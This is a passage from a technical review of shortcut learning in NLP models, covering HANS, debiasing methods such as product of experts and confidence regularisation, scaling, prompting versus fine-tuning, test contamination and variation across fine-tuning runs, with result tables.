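The method starts with a deliberately limited model that can use little except the shortcut. For HANS, Clark and colleagues trained a simple classifier on five facts about each MNLI pair: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether the premise contains all its words, what share it contains, and two measures of how similar the words of the two sentences are in meaning. They then trained BERT, the main model, in combination with this shortcut model. For each pair, the procedure multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results to add up to one:

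$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_{\text{main}} + \log p_{\text{bias}}).$$

Training reduces the error of the combined prediction $\hat p$ but changes only BERT's weights. At test time, only BERT's own prediction is used. This technique is called a product of experts. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed it for natural language inference at the same time.

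Suppose BERT has learned nothing yet and gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. The premise contains all the hypothesis's words, so the shortcut model gives 0.90 to entailment and 0.05 to each other label. Multiplying these by BERT's equal probabilities and normalising gives the same numbers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's combined probability. The pull, which is one minus that probability, measures how strongly training raises BERT's score for the correct label.

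| Correct label | Loss, combined | Loss, BERT alone | Pull, combined | Pull, BERT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| neutral | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

BERT therefore learns little from the pair that the shortcut gets right and a lot from the pair that the shortcut gets wrong. BERT has to give neutral 18 times the probability it gives entailment just for the combined model to rate the two labels equally. He et al. show that BERT learns nothing from a pair if the shortcut model is certain and right, and that training proceeds as usual if the shortcut model gives every label the same probability.

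Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with Bayes' rule. Let $s$ be the shortcut features of a pair and $r$ everything else about it. If $s$ and $r$ are independent once the label $c$ is known, then

$$p(c \mid s,r) \propto \frac{p(c \mid r)\,p(c \mid s)}{p(c)}.$$

The shortcut model estimates $p(c \mid s)$, so BERT has to learn only $p(c \mid r)$, the prediction from everything except the shortcut. MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so $p(c)$ makes no difference.

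The independence assumption often fails, and Clark and colleagues built a test case to show the consequences. They added a number to the start of each MNLI hypothesis that usually indicated the label, and another to the end that indicated whether the first was reliable. When the first number was unreliable, the main model, a recurrent network, should have given the label it indicated a probability of about 33%, but gave it 22.5%. The network had learned to use the second number to offset the shortcut model's errors. A variant called learned-mixin multiplies $\log p_{\text{bias}}$ by a factor that the network computes for each pair, so the network can turn the shortcut model off. This raised the probability to 34.5%.

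### Reweighting and softer labels

Example reweighting is simpler. It multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by one minus the probability that the shortcut model gives the correct label. In the example above, the weight is 0.10 if the label is entailment and 0.95 if it is neutral. Reweighting works only if the shortcut model is clearly right on some pairs and clearly wrong on others. Clark and colleagues tested a shortcut in which a number ruled out one of the three labels. The shortcut model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every pair, so the weights were nearly equal. Reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while product of experts reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a network trained without the misleading number.

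Both methods waste training data, because BERT learns little from pairs that the shortcut solves, even though they may also contain useful information. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation to avoid this. They first fine-tune a copy of BERT, the teacher, in the usual way. If the teacher gives label $j$ the probability $t_j$, and the shortcut model gives the correct label the probability $\beta$, the new target for label $j$ is

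$$\frac{t_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

A second copy of BERT learns to reproduce these targets instead of the original labels. If the teacher gives the correct label 98% and the other two 1% each, the targets become about 44%, 28% and 28% with $\beta = 0.90$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the correct label keeps more than 97%. The second copy therefore still learns the right answers to the easy pairs, but learns to be less confident about them.

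### Shortcuts that nobody has named

All these methods need a description of the shortcut. A second paper by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), replaced the description with a badly trained BERT. They had found that BERT learns shortcuts first. When they gave 30% of MNLI's pairs a number that usually matched the label, BERT soon got every test pair right where the number matched and almost none where it didn't. They therefore fine-tuned one copy of BERT on just 2,000 MNLI pairs for three epochs, which made it confident but only 60% to 70% accurate, and used it as the shortcut model when training another copy.

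Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used a small model instead. Their TinyBERT has 4 million weights and was trained on the whole training set, but reached only 67% on MNLI. On HANS it got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right and 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs. They also read 1,000 training pairs on which the model was confident and wrong. Most of these errors came from two shortcuts that took researchers several papers to identify. In 43% of the pairs, the model predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis containing a negation, and in another 43% it predicted "entailment" for a pair with at least five words in common.

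The method fails when the small model is too accurate. When the small model had 41 million weights, the main BERT got 97% of HANS's non-entailed pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI, which is worse than guessing. A strong small model solves most pairs without relying on shortcuts, so BERT learns mainly from the few pairs that the small model gets wrong.

### How much the scores improve

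The table shows accuracy in per cent for the smaller BERT before and after each treatment. The figure after ±, where the papers report one, is the standard deviation over five or six training runs. The last two HANS results are averages of the scores on the two halves.

| Method | Shortcut model | Source | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | overlap features | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
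| Product of experts | overlap features | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Product of experts | overlap features | Utama and colleagues, *Mind the Trade-off* | 84.6 → 83.0 | 61.1 ± 1.1 → 69.2 ± 2.6 |
| Confidence regularisation | overlap features | Utama and colleagues, *Mind the Trade-off* | 84.3 ± 0.3 → 84.3 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 1.1 → 69.1 ± 1.2 |
| Product of experts | BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | Utama and colleagues, *Unknown Biases* | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
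| Product of experts | TinyBERT | Sanh and colleagues | 84.5 ± 0.3 → 81.4 ± 0.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| The same, plus ordinary loss | TinyBERT | Sanh and colleagues | 84.5 ± 0.3 → 83.3 ± 0.2 | 62.4 → 67.9 |

Every method gains between five and eight points on HANS, and describing the shortcut in advance makes little difference. The methods differ more in how much they lower the MNLI score, and confidence regularisation doesn't lower it at all. Utama and colleagues tried to avoid this loss with product of experts by putting the shortcut model back at test time, which restored the MNLI score but also the original failure on HANS.

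With TinyBERT as the shortcut model, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, but its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, a shift from one kind of error to another that the averages don't show. The difference between how often BERT predicted entailment for entailed pairs and for non-entailed pairs rose from 25 to 38 points. BERT therefore got better at telling the two apart, but by much less than the 30-point gain on non-entailed pairs suggests.

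The same is true of PAWS, the test of reordered questions. In *Mind the Trade-off*, BERT trained on Quora questions correctly classified 96.9% of the paraphrases but only 9.8% of the non-paraphrases. Product of experts changed these figures to 71.0% and 49.9%, and confidence regularisation to 91.0% and 19.8%. Separation (the share of paraphrases labelled as paraphrases minus the share of non-paraphrases labelled that way) rose from 7 points to 21 and 11 respectively. Quora is a difficult case because word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of its training pairs, so the model has few pairs from which to learn anything else.

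### Do the gains come from removing the shortcut?

Part of the improvement does not depend on the shortcut model. Utama and colleagues also trained a second copy of BERT on the teacher's unaltered predictions, without a shortcut model. This raised the HANS score from 61.1% to 64.4%, about two fifths of the full method's gain.

Longer training can help too. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for more than 10 epochs, rather than the usual three, significantly improves its HANS performance in every setting tested. He and colleagues trained BERT for eight epochs with product of experts but only four without, so the extra epochs may account for part of their gain. They also found that using a shortcut model given only the hypothesis, which therefore could not detect overlap, raised F1 on the non-entailed overlap pairs from 7.8 to 79.8. Using a shortcut model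 designed to detect overlap raised it to only 70.9, although this gave better results than the hypothesis-only model on the subsequence and constituent pairs. A gain on HANS therefore does not prove that a method removed the shortcut it targeted.

### Rare counterexamples

Reweighting and product of experts give more weight to training pairs that contradict the shortcut, so the training data must contain some. He et al. note that if the shortcut gave the right label on every training pair, the main model would receive no training signal, and only new data could help.

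Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that ordinary fine-tuning depends on these pairs as well. BERT and similar models resist shortcuts better than older ones because they generalise from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples are scarce, they do as badly as models trained from scratch. On this account, pretraining helps models learn more from the few hundred MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule, but doesn't replace those pairs. The researchers suggest training on related tasks at the same time, which improved results on challenging examples without hurting the ordinary score, mostly because the models generalised better from the rare pairs.

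Another option is to have people write more counterexamples to the shortcuts. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people revise SNLI pairs, editing either the premise or the hypothesis so that the label changed. When the premise is edited, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so the hypothesis alone no longer reveals the answer. A recurrent network that saw only hypotheses scored 69% on SNLI's test set after training on SNLI, and 44% after training on a mixture of original and revised pairs. The mixture was also much smaller than SNLI, which may explain part of the drop.

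The table shows accuracy in per cent for models that saw both sentences.

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Revised test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 49.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 8,300, of which 6,600 revised | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 64.3 |

A model trained on 8,300 mixed examples did better on revised pairs than one trained on half a million ordinary examples. But the same editing process produced both the revised test pairs and the added training pairs, so the test is close to in-distribution for the model trained on the mixture.

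Results on other tests are mixed, and Joshi and He examined the question in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports the finding least favourable to the approach. Adding revised pairs improved accuracy on out-of-domain data, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs, and it sometimes made models less robust to challenge examples. A greater variety of word sequences in the training data accompanied the improvement, which suggests that small edits have a weakness because they repeat most of the original sentence and so add little variety.

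Less conservative edits may work better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely. Training on these rewrites gave better results than training on crowdsourced ones on most out-of-distribution sentiment tests, though the crowdsourced ones were still better for tests that people had written in the same way.

### Were the methods fitted to the test?

In learned-mixin, the main model can turn off the shortcut model on every example and use the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this, but they acknowledge that they chose its strength by the score on the challenge set. This tuning matters most for Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. With the penalty, an older reading model improved from 42.5 to 51.8 F1 on AddSent, compared with 47.2 for plain product of experts. The shortcut model for this test also ignored pronouns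 and numbers, because the distractors never repeat those from the question. Without that adjustment, the score with the penalty was 48.3.

The objection applies less to confidence regularisation, which has no such setting to choose. In their work on unknown shortcuts, Utama and colleagues chose every setting from the training data alone and still gained about as much on HANS. Knowing the shortcut may matter more on AddSent, however. Sanh and colleagues' product of experts, which was not told what the shortcut was, raised BERT's score there only from 54.0 to 54.9, while its score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 88.7 to 83.1.

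Gains on HANS also carry over poorly to other tests. He et al. ran their models on the stress tests of Naik et al., one of which adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. On that test, training with the overlap-based shortcut model, which gave the best overall results on HANS, lowered BERT's F1 for entailment from 19.2 to 15.0. The added phrase reduces word overlap, so a model that has become more reluctant to answer "entailment" may well do worse.

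In *Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI and tested them on four other inference datasets. The figures are changes in percentage points after confidence regularisation.

| Test set | BERT's accuracy | Overlap shortcut described | Shortcut not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
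| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 |

They conclude that addressing several shortcuts at once improves overall robustness more than targeting one. The results point that way, but the changes are small except on SICK, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between runs.

### Is the shortcut still inside the model?

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a probe to predict whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, using only the final vector of BERT's classification marker. They measured how easily the probe could do this by compression, which is the number of bits needed to list the answers without the vectors divided by the number needed with them. A value of 1 means the vectors don't help. The last column gives BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs.

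| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 ± 18.8 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 ± 4.8 |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 ± 4.8 |

Focal loss here is a form of reweighting that raises the weight $1 - p_{\text{bias}}$ to a chosen power. Overlap was easier to read from all eight treated models than from ordinarily fine-tuned ones, and a higher power made it easier still. On SNLI, two of the treated models were exceptions. Probes for grammatical properties, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, improved only slightly, so the better HANS scores don't seem to come from grammar becoming much easier to read.

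Mendelson and Belinkov say that this is not necessarily a bad trait, and BERT may not use everything a probe can read. The effect may arise because BERT, to compensate for the shortcut model during training, has to represent when that model will be confident, which means representing overlap. A model that detects full overlap could also use that overlap as a signal to check word order.

The effect isn't inevitable. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) introduces DCT, a method that works directly on the vectors, and reports that it was the only method tested that made several shortcuts harder to read from them. Removing information can do damage, though. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that after LEACE, a technique for erasing chosen information from a model's vectors, BERT got more of HANS's non-entailed pairs right, but its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell to 72%.

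### Results from 2026

*UNMASK* also repeats the comparison between ordinary training and several treatments, running each three times. JTT trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the model got wrong. The figures are BERT's percentage accuracy on HANS.

| Training | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
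| Ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| JTT | 34.2 ± 6.6 | 25.5 ± 3.6 | 34.0 ± 1.0 | 58.2 ± 2.1 |
| Product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
| LEACE | 50.2 ± 12.5 | 35.8 ± 25.5 | 34.3 ± 12.7 | 57.3 ± 4.2 |

The paper reports accuracy above 97% on the entailed pairs for every method except LEACE, but accuracy calculated from the overall scores is roughly 95% for product of experts and 85% for JTT. Product of experts helps most with overlap pairs and least with subsequences, as it did in 2019.

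*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests a newer method for dealing with shortcuts nobody has described, which adds components one at a time. The first component lowered BERT's HANS score from 59.0% to 56.6%, and the score reached 62.3% only after six components. In the same comparison, product of experts with hand-written overlap features scored 69.8%, but its accuracy on the worst of HANS's six parts was only 38.7%.

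## Do newer and larger models still fail these tests?

The training methods that target shortcuts raised BERT's HANS score by five to eight points. Switching to a larger or better-pretrained encoder can add more than twenty points and also raises the MNLI score. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned ten encoders on MNLI, using two training programs, one from a standard software library and one of their own. The table shows eight of the ten. Each HANS score averages the accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%.

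| Encoder | Weights (millions) | MNLI, library program | HANS, library program | MNLI, own program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT, smaller version | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT, larger version | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
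| RoBERTa, larger version | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT, smaller version | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT, larger version | 17 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 85.5 | 70.5 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rises by 13 to 15 points while HANS accuracy hardly changes. ALBERT has fewer weights than BERT-medium but does far better, so the number of weights can't be the most important factor. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, which makes it as deep as BERT despite its small size. Pretraining matters too, since the smaller RoBERTa matches the larger BERT with about a third of the weights.

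The smaller BERT scored 54% on HANS with one program and 69% with the other, although its MNLI score was almost the same. That gap is larger than the gain from any of the debiasing methods, so HANS scores from different papers are hard to compare. Bhargava and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning improves HANS scores while barely changing MNLI accuracy in the larger models. BERT still scored close to 50% on HANS when it encoded premise and hypothesis separately. Training only small added layers gave the larger RoBERTa 75.9%, which is lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

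Despite its higher score, RoBERTa still seems to favour "entailment" when it is unsure, as BERT does. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training pairs on which the smaller BERT and RoBERTa models had low confidence in the right label, and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. This leaves fewer words that visibly match, so a model using the overlap rule should answer "entailment" less often. Instead, accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 18 points for BERT and 12 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on contradictions fell by 29 points for BERT and 8 for RoBERTa.

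### The tests that still separate fine-tuned models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked which of the field's test sets are still worth using. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion weights. The four encoders were two sizes of RoBERTa and two of DeBERTa, a redesign of BERT that represents a word's identity and position with separate vectors. The other 15 models were five sizes of T5 and ten generative models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, which predict each word from the words before it.

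The last column below gives the best result by any model that scored at least 85% on the ordinary test for its training data. The earlier results come from previous sections, with HANS again averaged over its two halves. Figures are accuracies in per cent, except for the distractor test, which uses F1.

| Test | Earlier result | Best of the 19 |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced (Glockner and colleagues) | 65.6 (ESIM) | 97.9 |
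| "and true is true" added | 47.2 (sentence encoder) | 83.1 |
| "and false is not true" added | 39.5 (sentence encoder) | 76.8 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 55.5 (BERT) | 98.9 |
| HANS, subsequence | 51.5 (BERT) | 70.3 |
| HANS, constituent | 57.0 (BERT) | 71.2 |
| PAWS, Quora pairs | 33.5 (BERT) | 50.9 |
| One distractor sentence (AddOneSent) | 63.4 (BERT) | 85.0 |
| Edited film reviews | 84.2 (BERT) | 95.7 |
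| Edited yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 71.1 (RoBERTa) | 79.3 |

Each best score may come from a different model, so no single model need do this well throughout. (The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but this must be a slip, because the best scores on the three parts average only 80.1%.)

The overlap part of HANS is close to solved, and not only by very large models. The smaller DeBERTa, with 184 million weights, scored 98.5% on it after training on MNLI. Invalid passives make up a tenth of the overlap pairs, so DeBERTa got at most 15% of them wrong, whereas BERT got all of them wrong. BERT's failure on passives is therefore not a limit of encoders in general, and MNLI contains enough evidence for a better-pretrained encoder to learn to handle them.

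PAWS also tests word order, yet the best result is 50.9%, lower than the roughly 69% a program would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". The model with that result scored about 93% on ordinary Quora questions. It probably did worse on PAWS because few of the Quora training pairs show that word order matters.

Changing the training data can also make a large difference on HANS. Gupta and colleagues trained the largest T5 on WANLI instead of the older inference datasets. The model scored 99.0% on overlap, 97.8% on subsequences and 79.1% on constituents, although it got only 78.3% on WANLI's own test. But its lowest score on the stress tests of Naik and colleagues was 43.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best models trained on the older datasets. On ANLI, it scored between 53% and 70%, only a few points above the best of the others.

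### Other sources, simple abilities and automatic attacks

Some of the losses on text from another source have almost disappeared. BERT lost 14.9 points when trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, while a T5 with three billion weights lost 3.3. In the other direction, the largest T5 lost 1.3. Gupta and colleagues found 14 combinations of training and test data on which at least one model scored above 90% on the training dataset's own test set and lost no more than three points on the other. They advise against using these combinations to study robustness. Models trained on MNLI still do badly on DNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on dialogue, where the smallest loss for any of the 19 models was 14.8 points.

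Models appear to generalise worse on reading comprehension. OPT with 13 billion weights, trained on SQuAD, scored 91.3 F1 on SQuAD but 66.5 on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, and no other model lost less. However, the version with 6.7 billion weights scored only 60.3 on NewsQA when trained on NewsQA itself. Much of the apparent loss may therefore come from the difficulty of the test or the way the researchers scored it, rather than from the change in the source of the text.

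The 19 models did less well on CheckList. All of them scored above 89% on ordinary Quora questions, but no model scored above 95% on even half of the 53 CheckList tests for duplicate questions. On seven tests, none exceeded 60%. One of the seven changes a first name in one of two duplicate questions, so that "Hillary Clinton" becomes "Diana Clinton", and the model should then stop calling them duplicates. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy dropped by ten points or more from one size to the next. Two newer generative models with 13 billion weights, LLaMA-2 and Tülu-2, did no better than the largest T5.

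Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5, a T5 trained to follow instructions, on the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Flan-T5 was much more consistent than the 2020 models on four of the datasets, including IMDb and ROPES, but its consistency was still low on all except IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, its ordinary scores were better but its consistency was not. Having the model write out its reasoning did not raise consistency on any dataset.

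Automatic attacks exaggerated how fragile the models were. TextFooler, for example, replaces words with supposed synonyms until the model's answer changes, and researchers usually count every changed answer as a success. By that count, TextFooler succeeded against the largest GPT-2 on 94.9% of the MNLI pairs the model had got right. The rate fell to 6% when Gupta and colleagues counted a success only if the correct label was still the same and a separate classifier, trained to spot altered text, did not flag the pair.

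A classifier that detects altered text protects a system but does not make the model less fragile, and the researchers had trained this one on TextFooler's own edits. The condition on labels is more relevant to earlier results. GPT-4 judged that three of the five attacks they tested changed the correct label of about 40% of MNLI pairs on average. GPT-4's judgements were wrong an estimated 10% to 20% of the time, but a researcher who read a sample of TextFooler's MNLI edits found that 35% had no clear label. Many apparent failures on "label-preserving" edits were therefore reasonable answers, because the edit had changed the correct label or left the pair without a clear one.

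### Fine-tuning and prompting at equal size

Users of large generative models often do not fine-tune them. With in-context learning, a user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This could avoid shortcuts because the model has little opportunity to learn the patterns of a large dataset.

Early comparisons seemed to show that prompting generalises better than fine-tuning, but they usually compared a very large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2023), for example, compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with RoBERTa, which has about 355 million. Two other papers interpret its result in different ways. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two models did about equally well on HANS after training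 on MNLI, and takes this as a sign that size may not be enough. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) cites it among the papers claiming that prompting generalises better, and objects to the difference in size.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore compared the two methods on the same seven OPT models, which have from 125 million to 30 billion weights. They gave both methods 16 examples and repeated the comparison with ten different samples. The fine-tuned models answered "Yes" or "No" through their existing word-prediction layer instead of a new classification layer. The training examples came from either MNLI, without its neutral pairs, or RTE, a smaller inference dataset. The test was the overlap part of HANS.

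Fine-tuned models with 6.7 or 13 billion weights scored 8 to 12 points higher on HANS than prompted models of the same size. At 30 billion weights, the two methods were about equal, and neither worked well in the smallest models. The poor results of small fine-tuned models are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning itself causes the failure.

These figures are for whichever version saved during training scored best on ordinary data. When Mosbach and colleagues instead chose the version that scored best on HANS, some smaller models also generalised well. Fifty HANS pairs were enough to tell the good versions from the bad. Selecting versions this way is practical for someone who knows which failure to look for, but it means the test is no longer unfamiliar.

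Sixteen training examples contain far less support for the overlap rule than MNLI's full training set. Adding examples, up to 128, improved the larger models' HANS scores, but the smallest models improved only on ordinary data. The PAWS experiment was inconclusive because most models had not learned the Quora task from 16 examples.

### Prompted models on HANS

Mueller and colleagues tested ten larger models by prompting alone. Each prompt contained eight MNLI examples followed by a HANS pair phrased as a question, such as "Is it definitely true that the lawyer advised the actor?" They used 100 entailed and 100 non-entailed pairs for each of the three heuristics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

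| Model | Entailed, all | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 99 | 70 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97 | 99 | 50 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 82 | 27 | 9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 97 | 94 | 48 | 49 |
| PaLM | 98 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 78 | 36 | 3 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 94 | 99 | 78 | 27 |

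The models, like the best fine-tuned ones, get most of the overlap pairs right but do much worse on the narrower heuristics. They rarely confuse who did what to whom, which was the most general failure of the older encoders. Their remaining errors involve clauses inside longer sentences and words such as "unless", "or" and "probably". People also have trouble with some of these pairs. GPT-4 gets 97% of entailed pairs and 64% of the others right. It is more accurate overall than the crowdworkers who took HANS, but most of its errors, unlike theirs, are in the direction that the heuristics predict.

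Size does not explain the differences. Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with further training on instructions and human demonstrations, does worse than PaLM on all three kinds of non-entailed pair. Each cell in the table is based on 100 pairs, so differences of less than about ten points may be due to chance, but most of the large gaps are well over ten points.

Asking the models to analyse the sentences before answering mostly made their results worse. Mueller and colleagues wrote sample analyses that named the agent, object and verb of each sentence. With these in the prompt, GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) fell from 81% to 59% on non-entailed pairs and Llama 2 fell from 68% to 51%, though both improved on entailed pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped below 10% on both kinds of pair. No heuristic would produce that result, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2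 trained further on program code, improved on non-entailed pairs and got worse on entailed ones. These results concern one style of hand-written analysis, and another prompt might work better.

GPT-4 seemed able to handle the grammar involved. In another experiment, the models had to turn statements into questions. The correct question for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks" begins with "Haven't", the main clause's auxiliary, but moving the first auxiliary would put "Have" at the start. The eight examples in the prompt fitted both rules. With sample analyses written as program code, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) both scored 97% on sentences where the rules disagree. When nonsense words replaced variable names such as "main_subject", GPT-3.5 fell to 76%, while GPT-4 still scored 96%. So GPT-4 could find the main clause when rearranging a sentence, yet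 it often accepted a subordinate clause or a stray run of words as entailed. This resembles the gap between what probes found in BERT and what BERT used, though the prompts for the two tasks also differed.

Small prompted models may fail these tests because they are poor at inference in general. Gupta and colleagues gave eight examples to Mistral, a generative model with seven billion weights, and it scored between 54% and 59% on the three parts of HANS. But it also scored below 70% on ordinary inference tests, so it had hardly learned the task, and its HANS score is weak evidence of whether it relied on shortcuts.

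*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) reports the accuracy of five small open models on ordinary test sets, with up to 15 examples in the prompt. On MNLI, the best were Gemma 2 (nine billion weights) at 80.9% and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) at 80.7%, both below the 84.6% that the smaller version of BERT reached in 2018. Llama 3.2 (three billion) reached 50.4%. When the prompt held a single example, its label often affected the result, and most of the models did best with an example labelled as entailment. On MNLI, Phi-4-mini gave nearly everything the same label until it had seen more than five examples. Dikaios and colleagues used no challenge set, so their results do not show whether these models take the shortcuts that HANS tests for.

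The models that Mueller and colleagues tested on HANS all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do. The HANS results for encoders also predate ModernBERT and the other encoders released since December 2024, so they don't show whether those have the weaknesses of BERT or the strengths of DeBERTa.

### Have the tests entered the training data?

HANS has been public, with its labels, since 2019, so generative models, which train on huge amounts of web text, may have been trained on it. Mueller and colleagues say they cannot rule out that their sentence-transformation data were also in the models' training text. When they asked the GPT models, none replied that it had seen the data. Google's Bard, which was not part of the experiment, replied that it had seen tests such as HANS. Neither answer is good evidence, because models have no reliable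 record of their training data.

Training on the related ordinary datasets is better documented. Flan-T5's instruction training included the training data for every contrast-set task that Gupta and colleagues gave it except CondaQA. This makes Flan-T5 closer to a fine-tuned model than to one that learns a task from eight examples, although training on the ordinary data is not the same as training on the edited examples. Dikaios and colleagues could not tell whether the Llama models' uneven results came from training on particular tasks or from leaked test data.

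Leaked answers would normally raise a score, so contamination probably doesn't explain GPT-4's errors on subsequences. Contamination is a more serious problem for high scores. If a model released in 2026 labelled every HANS pair correctly, it might have learned the grammar, or it might have been trained on HANS or one of the many papers that print its examples.

A program can generate new HANS pairs with different nouns and verbs. A model that had memorised the published pairs would fail on these, but one that had learned the templates could still pass. Even after training on most of the HANS patterns, BERT did very badly on a few that McCoy and colleagues had withheld. A fair test of a model that may have seen HANS therefore needs new constructions as well as new words.

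## What can a score on one challenge set prove?

In the original HANS experiment, BERT got none of the non-entailed pairs with a swapped subject and object right. To conclude from this that BERT ignores word order when it judges entailment, we have to assume that the copy of BERT in the experiment was typical, that a shortcut caused the errors rather than something else about the sentences, and that other tests would give similar results.

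### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, to find out how typical one copy is. The copies had the same pretrained weights and training pairs, and differed only in the random starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the pairs. On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

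The copies differed much more on HANS. The table shows percentage accuracy on non-entailed pairs, next to the scores from the original experiment.

| Non-entailed pairs | Original experiment | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap pairs | 16 | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| – prepositional phrases | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
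| – passives | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All subsequence pairs | 4 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| All constituent pairs | 16 | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |
| – clause after "if" or "unless" | 50 | 14 | 41 | 70 | 12 |

BERT scored 0% on both swaps and passives in the original experiment. Almost any copy would have scored close to zero on passives, but scores on swaps varied widely, and zero was the very lowest. The swap scores still support a weaker claim, that none of the 100 copies had learned to handle this construction reliably. Even the best reached only 66%, and guessing between the two answers would give 50%.

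### How many runs does a comparison need?

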